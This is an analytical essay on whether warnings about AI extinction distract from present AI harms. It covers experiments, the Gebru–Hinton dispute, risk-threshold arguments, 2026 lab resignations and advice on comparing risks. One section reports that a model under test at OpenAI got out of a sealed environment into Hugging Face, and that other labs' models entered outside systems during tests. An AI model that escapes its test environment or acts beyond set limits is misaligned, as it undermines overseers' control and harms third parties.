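The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment had a corrected P value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Participants were rating how much present harms would matter, not how likely they were, so a fall is what you would expect if thinking about extinction makes everything else look small. But the fall didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had people rate every statement instead of one of each type. Judging from the third experiment's published figures, the true effect was probably between a fall of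 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a small fall is possible but one of 0.42 seems unlikely.

The title is therefore a little stronger than the evidence. In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the study, Hoes made the more careful claim that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

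### What the headlines couldn't test

The five headlines changed beliefs about extinction by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Such a small increase in concern had little chance of displacing concern about anything else. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes, and years of news coverage might have a larger effect.

The three ratings also measure beliefs about AI, not how worried people felt or what they would give up. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, perhaps because they weren't imagining everyone's death, or because a ten-point scale can't represent one outcome being millions of times worse than another. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about things closer to action, such as a petition for responsible AI development, but the article discusses only the three ratings. The experiments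 didn't measure effects on budgets or laws.

People in the experiments read headlines saying that AI might destroy humanity, but the headlines didn't rank this risk above others, such as biased software. The experiments therefore test whether hearing about one risk distracts people from another, but not whether ranking the risks offends them. A man who lost his benefits to a faulty algorithm might be just as worried about such algorithms after hearing that extinction is the bigger problem, and still feel insulted.

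Researchers could test both by adding a group that reads headlines saying outright that AI's present harms are small compared with the risk of extinction. Participants could then divide an imaginary budget between the two problems and say whether they thought the writer cared about people AI has already harmed. It's quite possible that the ranking would offend many readers but not change how they divide the budget, or the reverse.

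### The distraction claim, premise by premise

The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk from AI draws attention or resources away from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, assembled versions of it from the media into one argument:

1. Because of talk about existential risk, (a) AI attracts more hype and investment, (b) tech executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation, (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and (d) politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.
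2. If talk about existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so their reasons are worth checking.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT probably explains both this growth and much of the alarm about AI.

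Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing about executives and companies. They argue that executives dominate policy discussions because they were already powerful, and that industries such as tobacco have usually played down their risks. That's true, but the history of other industries makes it stranger that AI executives sign statements about extinction. Critics suspect they do so because a distant danger does less harm to their business than a present one. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this would be a risky strategy, since frightened voters may demand regulation now. Their evidence on what companies talk about is thin. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that OpenAI staff accused the company of stopping them from warning regulators. The Gemini example shows that a company will respond to a present harm when it is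 embarrassing, which hardly anyone denies.

The evidence on politicians is better. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. These politicians were hearing a great deal about extinction and still acted on present harms. But the time legislators spent on the vetoed bill was time they couldn't spend on other problems.

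Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise. They argue that attention isn't always zero-sum, because someone who starts to worry about AI may pay closer attention to AI as a whole. The first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments is consistent with this. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone concerned with present harms might fund the removal of bias and abuse from training data, while someone concerned with extinction might think this does nothing to reduce that risk.

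A bigger gap in their case is that much of their evidence shows only that attention to present harms hasn't fallen. Critics need only show that it would otherwise have risen faster. If yearly grants for work on present harms rose from £10 million to £15 million, but would have reached £25 million had nobody talked about extinction, that talk would be costing the work £10 million a year, even though its budget grew.

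### News coverage, grants and expert opinion

News coverage of AI seems to focus more on other risks than on existential ones. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the six types of risk it found, societal risks were the most common and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looked at six countries using a different list of risks, and socioeconomic and environmental harms ranked highest. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, also found more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures.

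These counts show that the press writes about much besides extinction, contrary to what some critics say. But an average over nearly three years can hide a few weeks of heavy coverage of extinction, as in the spring of 2023, and one front page can matter more to a minister than fifty short items about chatbots.

Grants to organisations that work on AI's present harms didn't stop either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after extinction became front-page news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms,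 but didn't say over how many years.

Most of these figures come from a 2023 blog post that Swoboda and colleagues rely on. Its author works in AI governance, closer to the safety side. The grants are public, but two recipients make a small sample, and foundations can take many months to change direction. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but we can't tell from them whether the $200 million would have been $400 million without the competition, or whether alarm about AI helped to raise it.

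Experts don't all focus on extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 specialists each picked, from a list of 24, the three types of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6%. The question covered only five years, which probably favoured present harms, but the results show no sign that concern about one risk displaced concern about the rest.

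### Displacement inside institutions

Critics can accept all of this and still have a good argument, because a few hundred officials, grant-makers and company managers decide most of what gets done about AI, and they could change course while the public goes on worrying about the same things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around harms already documented.

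Someone can make this version of the claim without dismissing existential risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously too, but worry that extreme positions, such as those about superintelligence, undermine the governance of AI.

The clearest example of a fixed agenda is the two-day AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered topics related to existential risk, while democracy, human rights and fairness shared the fourth. The organisers defended this agenda by saying that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms, which is a reasonable division of labour as long as those bodies do the work.

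Staff are limited too. Suppose a government hears warnings about extinction and sets up an AI institute with 40 employees. Thirty test whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, and ten check the software that decides who gets benefits. Claimants have lost 30 checkers if the government would otherwise have hired 40 people to check benefits software, but they have gained ten if it would have hired nobody, so both sides could see the institute as support for their view.

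Companies have another reason to focus on future risks. A firm might support rules that apply only once its models reach some dangerous capability, because those rules cost it nothing today. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such laws could in principle distract from present harms, but they don't think politicians have taken that approach.

Not all critics still believe in institutional displacement. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, used to make the distraction argument but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought neither public opinion nor policy had borne it out, and that since Biden's order the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were reluctant to work together. This is one informed person's judgment, and to measure displacement researchers would need records of how regulators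 divide their staff, what legislatures hold hearings on, and which applications foundations turn down after they change their priorities. They would also need to estimate what these institutions would have done otherwise, perhaps by comparing countries where officials heard a lot about extinction with countries where they heard little.

Even good records wouldn't settle whether displacement is bad. A regulator who moves staff from a smaller danger to a larger one may be doing the right thing. Someone who calls existential risk a "distraction" has already assumed that it deserves less attention than it gets. That assumption may be right, but it is a claim about the size of the risk and what anyone can do about it. People who expect AI to kill their children may find the word as dismissive as a flood victim finds "this won't wipe out humanity".

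## The dispute over present and future harms from AI

The argument over how to rank AI's dangers grew out of a dispute between Google and one of its researchers. By the time anyone compared present harms with extinction on national television, many people in AI ethics already thought the industry punished those who warned about its products.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she was one of the few Black women at Google Research. She and six colleagues wrote a paper about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It called them "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without understanding them.

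Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) summarises part of the argument. Language models are trained on text from websites whose users aren't typical of the population (fewer than 15% of Wikipedia's contributors were women or girls), and they reproduce and may amplify those sites' prejudices. When researchers in California prompted GPT-2, an early model, with "the man worked as", it continued with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart", but when the prompt was about a woman, it described her as a prostitute. Companies can't fix this just by filtering out offensive words, because that also removes words that minorities have reclaimed.

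Gebru said the paper had passed Google's usual review before she heard that all the Google employees had to take their names off it. She offered to remove hers if the company made some changes, such as telling her who had criticised the paper, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. She also emailed a group of women colleagues, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices". The next day she learned she no longer had a job. Google said she had resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, said the paper raised valid concerns but "ignored too much relevant research". In 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her exit.

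The two sides disagree mainly about whether saying you might resign counts as resigning. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called her dismissal "an act of retaliation".

### "Existentially serious"

Geoffrey Hinton, who also worked at Google then, made no public comment on Gebru's departure. After he left in May 2023 to warn about AI, CNN's Jake Tapper asked him about his silence. Hinton replied that Gebru's ideas "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

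If "existentially" means threatening humanity's survival, Hinton was probably right, since biased software can ruin lives but is very unlikely to wipe out the species. But Tapper had asked about his silence, and whether Google treated Gebru fairly doesn't depend on whether she was studying the world's largest risk. Suppose a hospital sacks a nurse for reporting dirty instruments, and someone asks a surgeon there why they didn't defend the nurse. It would be strange for the surgeon to reply that heart disease kills more people. Listeners interpreting Hinton's reply in the way Grice described could reasonably conclude that he hadn't thought Gebru's concerns important enough to speak up for her.

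Hinton later gave *Rolling Stone* a better answer. He said he had not dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. He stood by his ranking but added that bias and discrimination are "happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The magazine then summed him up as more concerned about "his hypothetical than the present reality", which omits his statement that the present harms are urgent.

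The best-known reply came from Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. She had organised Google staff against a military contract before leaving the company in 2019. She says Google forced her out, but Google says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said that today's harms fall hardest on groups such as Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers. She took Hinton's remark to mean "Those aren't existential to me." She argued that a man with millions of dollars has little to fear from biased software but would lose his position if machines became more powerful than men like him.

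Hinton used "existential" to mean threatening humanity's survival, while Whittaker used it to mean harm that can wreck a particular person's life. In 2023, for example, police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours because facial recognition software had wrongly matched her to a suspect. Someone in her position could easily hear "not existentially serious" as "not very serious".

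Whittaker's guess about Hinton's motives is much weaker. Extinction would kill poor people along with rich ones, so he could fear it without caring only about men like himself. She also said there was no evidence that these models have a spark of consciousness, but Hinton worried that machines would outwit people, and a chess program can beat you without being conscious. She added that people can still unplug the servers. According to *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* (O'Brien, 2023), Hinton told a conference that week that AI systems would learn how to manipulate people from everything people have written. If they did, people might not want to unplug the servers.

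### Credit, retaliation and race

Whittaker's complaints about how the industry treats people who give warnings hold up whether or not Hinton was right about extinction.

One dispute was about who got credit for warning about AI. Hinton's warning put him on the front page of the *New York Times*. Whittaker said that the earliest and most specific concerns had generally come from women, particularly women of colour, and that people found these easy to ignore until they heard them "from the father". Years before, Gebru and the researcher Joy Buolamwini had shown that face-classification software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% of white men. Buolamwini recalled people asking why she focused on Black women, although she was studying men and women of many skin tones.

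This is a little unfair to Hinton, because he was warning about machines that nobody had built yet, while Gebru and Buolamwini had measured faults in existing products. But the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had asked whether language models could be too big. If Google had listened, it might have been slower to build the kind of system that later frightened Hinton.

The complaint about retaliation is stronger. Whittaker argued that warnings only work if people can give them safely, so anyone who stays silent while a company punishes a colleague for speaking up is tacitly accepting the retaliation. This matters just as much to people who worry about extinction, since employees would probably be among the first to notice an AI system escaping control. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 to warn about AI and refused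 to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. The same protection for employees would have helped both Gebru and Kokotajlo, even though they feared very different things.

Race and gender affected both how people heard the ranking and who got the credit. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, told *Rolling Stone* that people who fear extinction from AI often don't suffer structural inequality, because they are wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape it. Those advantages may help explain what they notice, and are a good reason to check what such a group has left out when it lists AI's dangers. They aren't evidence that the group is wrong about extinction.

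Margaret Mitchell, another former leader of Google's ethics team, lost her job there after Gebru did. She told O'Brien that it was "a privilege" for Hinton to jump from discrimination and hate "to worry about something farther off". To people who knew this history, a famous man who had said nothing when a Black woman lost her job was now telling the public that her concerns were less serious than his. Viewers who had never heard of Gebru might have taken Hinton's remark as only an estimate of probabilities.

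Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's top prize with Hinton, told O'Brien that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. But he described both the short-term and long-term dangers as very serious and didn't say which was worse. He had also spent years warning about job losses and biased data, so it would have been hard to accuse him of ignoring them.

### The extinction statement and *Nature*'s editorial

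Later that May, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signers included Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The statement compares risks without minimising them. It puts AI beside two dangers that are widely taken seriously, and doesn't mention bias or surveillance. Critics objected partly to that omission and partly to the signatures of people who sell AI. AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, a repost of an extract from a book by Buolamwini, makes both points. She argued that calling hypothetical harms more important draws money and legislators' attention away from existing ones. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle this, because they measured public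 beliefs. Buolamwini wasn't against preventing deadly AI systems, but said that companies which claim to fear their own tools could show it by not releasing them.

In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024) recounts in *Big bang, low bar* that the editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with "serious discussion about actual risks", and likened the talk of doom to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues.

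### How improbable a catastrophe can be and still deserve attention

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, thought *Nature* had overlooked a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Price doesn't write this as a formula, but a simple version would be:

a precaution is worth taking if probability of the disaster > cost of the precaution ÷ harm it would prevent

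Suppose a precaution costs as much as society would normally spend to save 80 lives, and would certainly prevent the disaster. If the disaster would kill 800 people, the precaution is worth taking only if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10. If it would kill 8 billion, a chance of 1 in 100 million is enough.

Ordinary institutions already set their standards by how much harm a mistake would do. Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who pointed out that emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

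Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that seals in the rockets might fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights. This figure is hard to apply to AI, because an airline's risk is per flight and it's unclear what would count as one flight in AI development. Price admits the comparison is very crude.

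Critics can object that these probabilities are guesses. Price answers that the *Challenger* engineers hadn't run large trials either, and that people who manage risks often have to rely on rough expert judgment. Critics can also object that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But someone who can invent a disaster can also invent a large probability, so his reply works only if the people giving the estimates deserve some trust, which critics dispute.

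The rule also supports less than some people might want. It is a good argument for studying the risk of extinction, because that costs little. Pausing a whole industry costs far more, so the probability would have to be higher to justify it. Passing the test also doesn't make one danger more important than another. Biased software passes easily, since it is already harming people. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and, using the critics' favourite word, calls the recent polarisation "a wholly unnecessary distraction".

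Price's essay doesn't mention Gebru, but some of its advice fits her case well and could have helped Google's managers in 2020. Price warns that disrespecting a messenger because you dislike the message is a danger sign, and that good institutions guard against the resentment other parts of an organisation may feel towards its safety team.

### Rankings in the other direction

*Nature* contrasted existential risk with "actual risks", implying that existential risk isn't real. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* is more explicit. It lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and says that these, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity", are the real threat. Like Hinton, the article ranks one danger below the other, but in the opposite order.

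Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive expects 800 million deaths on average. When a critic calls this harm "imagined", that person can hear it as a claim that those people don't count. Usually the critic only thinks the probability is close to zero. Likewise, Hinton may only have thought that extinction would be worse than discrimination. In both cases the listener hears an estimate as a judgment about victims.

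"Speculative" can mean that something is uncertain or that somebody made it up. Extinction from AI is speculative in the first sense, but so are next year's road deaths, since nobody knows who will die. Unlike road deaths, extinction from AI has no past cases, which is a reason to distrust any precise estimate of its probability, including zero.

Safety researchers clearly resent this language, but it's harder to show that they resent it on behalf of future victims. Price called *Nature*'s dismissiveness "little short of reckless" because so much was at stake, but he also objected that the editorial had impugned scientists' motives. Scott Alexander, who writes a blog sympathetic to AI safety, mostly defends people who warn about AI against the charge that they are helping companies sell it. Like Whittaker, Price and Alexander are partly defending colleagues they think critics have treated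 unfairly.

The two kinds of offence differ, though. Woodruff can hear her own arrest described as the smaller problem. A safety researcher who hears the risk of human extinction called a "fantasy" may fear for their children but isn't grieving for them, because the catastrophe hasn't happened. On the other hand, the people who would die in it can't yet speak as victims, as those already harmed can.

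### September 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 9 September 2026, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". Taken literally, this claim ranks AI above nuclear weapons.

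Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. His post had over 37 million views. That Saturday, 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace.

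Many of the replies said that extinction was the wrong thing to worry about, but they differed about what people should worry about instead:

- Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that AI was already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse.
- Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, thought that blindly believing such warnings meant missing real risks such as economic and social upheaval.
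- Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, was concerned with data centres and AI in war.
- Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, named fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes that undermine democracy.

Each of these is also a ranking, and someone whose main concern is missing from the list could object for the same reason Gebru's supporters objected to Hinton's.

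Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, defended Coxon against people who were smearing him, and accepted that people at the AI companies mean what they say. His best argument is that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted power, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill everyone, and he has never seen anyone do this convincingly. That is a reason to think extinction is unlikely, and it doesn't require comparing victims. But it doesn't rule out an AI catastrophe that kills a great many people without killing everyone.

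Marcus also argues that warnings of doom have made AI companies richer, because investors put in large sums each time. This is hard to check, since investors have many other reasons to favor AI. Natasha Lennard, a columnist at *The Intercept*, shares the suspicion but notes that AI stocks fell in the days around the executives' warnings.

Lennard declined to guess what the executives believed, but wrote that warning about extinction gives them "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the damage AI is already known to do. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Coxon's resignation a few days earlier seems a simpler explanation. But a warning can be convenient for a company even if nobody planned it, and listeners have good reason to watch what the company asks for next.

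The science writer Philip Ball also believed that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He complained that journalists hadn't asked how Hubinger arrived at his number, which seemed "plucked out of thin air". That's a fair question about any estimate, and critics who treat the risk as negligible should answer it too. In a longer essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the framing matters more than the probabilities, because the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate and journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best.

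The dispute over whose warnings the public listens to had partly reversed since 2023. Whittaker had complained that the public ignored insiders like Gebru until a famous man spoke. Ball objected that the public was now listening to insiders, including a junior researcher, and thought that working in the industry made them less reliable. These positions are compatible, because an insider can report accurately on what a company is doing and still be a poor judge of how the world might end. Coxon was a good source on what his colleagues feared, but that doesn't establish whether they were right.

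Alexander's reply disputed the charge that AI companies invented the danger. It cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half of them put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that the fear didn't begin as marketing. But it doesn't answer Lennard, who was talking about the effect of the warnings, or Marcus and Ball, who had already accepted that the warnings were sincere.

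The replies also didn't divide neatly by politics. On the day Lennard's column appeared, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation*, another left-wing publication, to be afraid, and called for aggressive regulation. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* took neither side, saying that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction, and asking why private companies should have so much power over the future.

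Gebru had not softened her view. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), an interview after she won a Right Livelihood Award, she said that executives advertise their systems as superintelligent to avoid discussing how faulty they are. She also said they are lobbying to regulate themselves to escape liability under existing laws. The headline adds another meaning to "existential risk", a term that by then was almost useless for settling which danger was bigger.

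### When a test reaches a real company

When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to a recent incident at OpenAI. The company was testing a model in an environment meant to be sealed, but the model got out and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests.

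Ball thought this was a feeble answer, and he was right that a break-in is a long way from extinction. He cites Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, who explained that the engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. She said the model wasn't out of control, because its operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. She concluded that OpenAI simply lacked proper security.

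Her explanation is probably right, but the incident is still relevant to people who worry about losing control of AI. Safety researchers have long worried about systems that pursue a task beyond the limits their makers intended, and this system did so because of ordinary human carelessness. An off switch helps only if someone notices in time that they need it, and a more capable system might be harder to catch.

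The incident was therefore both a present harm, because it involved a real company that hadn't agreed to take part in the test, and a small example of something critics had called speculative. It also makes it hard to avoid the question of who was responsible, which AI ethics researchers have pressed for years. Ball objects to headlines that said the model had "gone rogue", and to a report OpenAI commissioned that described its agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters", because such language shifts blame from the company to the software. People who fear extinction should worry about that too, since a company that can blame its software has less reason to secure it.

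### Whether researchers are quarrelling

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, searched 3,555 research papers for signs that AI safety and AI ethics researchers spend much of their time attacking each other, as someone who followed only the news might think. About half were ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. The rest were safety papers from an existing collection and the work of 35 labs and individual researchers.

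They had an AI model read each paper and score how much it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. A paper that engaged closely but treated the other side only as an opponent counted as confrontational. They found that 95.4% of the papers didn't engage substantially with the other field and that 32 were confrontational.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
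|---|---|---|
| Confronts it | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |
| Puts its concerns alongside its own without much engagement | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Engages with it and looks for common ground | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but few of them were. The confrontational category also includes reasoned criticism, such as the argument that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they can't identify deliberate refusals from their scoring. A paper on how to make a robot explore safely would count as disengaged, even though it has little reason to discuss biased hiring.

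The scores are also rough. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figure is higher than an independent check would give. But the overall finding would change only if the model had missed a great many hostile papers.

Despite their dispute, AI safety and AI ethics researchers both study how to explain what a model is doing, how to design tests that measure what they are meant to, and whose values a system should follow. They mostly work on these problems separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped coauthorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted authors into safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers,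 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category.

They describe the links between the fields as fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes from one field to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with the divide. Their measure of distance is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. Still, the gap isn't enormous, and about half of the authors with at least two papers fell into the mixed category.

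Both studies suggest that the quarrel is mostly public, and that in academic work, the two fields' researchers are more likely to ignore each other than to fight. Neither study covers the places where people argue, such as X, podcasts, newspapers and online forums, and both sets of papers end in 2025, before Coxon resigned. The studies also can't show what researchers privately think of each other. Two people who have never written a paper together may get on well, but researchers who have never worked with anyone from the other field may know it mainly through remarks like Hinton's and replies like Whittaker's.

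## How people who warn about AI can compare risks

When Jake Tapper asked Geoffrey Hinton about his silence over Timnit Gebru, Hinton could have explained his silence without ranking her concerns below his own. People who warn about AI often compare risks when nothing depends on the comparison, and in those cases they can leave it out.

### When someone needs a comparison

Some decisions depend on comparing risks. A foundation may have £10 million to give away and £30 million of good applications, or a legislature may have time for only one AI bill. People in these positions compare risks whether or not they say so, and if they do it openly, others can check their reasoning.

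A researcher who only wants the public to take extinction seriously can describe that risk on its own, explaining how it might happen and what would make it less likely. The audience learns nothing about extinction from hearing that biased software is a smaller problem. If people need a sense of scale, the researcher can use a comparison that has no victims, such as a coin toss. A 10% chance is slightly less than the chance of tossing three heads in a row. Alexandra Freeman's complaint about lottery odds also applies to this comparison, since knowing the odds of a coin toss doesn't help anyone decide how to feel about dying.

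Speakers hardly need to rank risks to get attention either. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 71% of American voters have a negative view of how AI will affect society.

If a decision requires comparing risks, several remedies might make the comparison sound less dismissive. In the table, "tested" means researchers tried the remedy, or something close to it, on a risk comparison. "Borrowed" means the evidence comes from other kinds of remarks or decisions, and "advice" means the remedy rests on experience or argument. Even the tests mostly measured things other than whether the comparison sounded dismissive, such as how risky people thought a factory was.

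| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Say what the comparison is for | Tested, with mixed results |
| Compare the same risk over time or under different policies | Tested, with little benefit |
| Answer the expected objection first | Tested, and it helped |
| Compare actions instead of groups of victims | Borrowed |
| Show concern as well as calculation | Borrowed |
| Admit your stake | Borrowed |
| Name the measure | Advice |
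| Wait while people are grieving | Advice |

### Giving a reason or denying a fault

Listeners who don't know why someone is comparing two dangers often guess that the speaker means "you're making too much of this." The speaker can give the reason so they don't have to guess, for example by saying "The trustees have to divide one budget between these problems tomorrow."

The closest test was one of the repeats of the asbestos trial, in which some of the mock jurors read a passage that explained and justified the comparison. Johnson found that they reacted less negatively than the others, but the difference was no longer clear after he accounted for jurors' existing beliefs about asbestos and risk. Because the passage argued for the comparison, the result is also weak evidence of how people would react to a speaker who claims only to be giving context.

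Johnson also advised officials who call a risk acceptable to stress that this is their agency's judgment and that other people may reach a different one. Someone who ranks AI's dangers could do the same. This would be both polite and accurate, because the ranking depends partly on values.

Many speakers try a disclaimer, such as "I don't mean to dismiss the people AI has already harmed, but...". This can backfire. *I Don't Mean to Sound Arrogant, but . . .* (El-Alayli, Myers and colleagues, 2008) tested five explanations for why disclaimers about arrogance, laziness and selfishness can make a speaker look worse. The best-supported explanation was that a disclaimer leads the audience to expect a remark that shows the unwanted trait, so they see more of that trait in the speaker. By the same reasoning, someone who hears "I don't mean to dismiss these victims" would listen for a dismissal. This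 is only a plausible extension, because the study didn't test disclaimers about callousness.

Disclaimers can also help. Hamilton, Vohs and McGill (2014), in *The Use of Dispreferred Markers in Word of Mouth Communication*, studied phrases such as "I don't want to be mean, but..." in product reviews. In a Chicago Booth interview, *Ann L. McGill Doesn't Want to Be Mean*, McGill explained that readers of a harsh review have to work out whether the reviewer is a crank, and that such a phrase signals that the reviewer knows criticism is unpleasant. But she also said that some of these phrases have become "a license to kill", and that people who hear one should expect a harsh attack.

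Speakers are probably safer explaining why they are making the comparison than denying that they mean to dismiss anyone. A flood victim who hears "I'm not saying you don't matter" still won't know why the speaker brought up a pandemic, which the sentence about the trustees explains.

### Comparing policies and actions

A speaker can avoid setting one group of victims against another by comparing the same risk at different times. For example, a police force could report how often facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest before and after the force required officers to find other evidence. The 1988 manual for chemical plant managers ranked this kind of comparison among the best, but the people who rated the manual's examples didn't share that preference.

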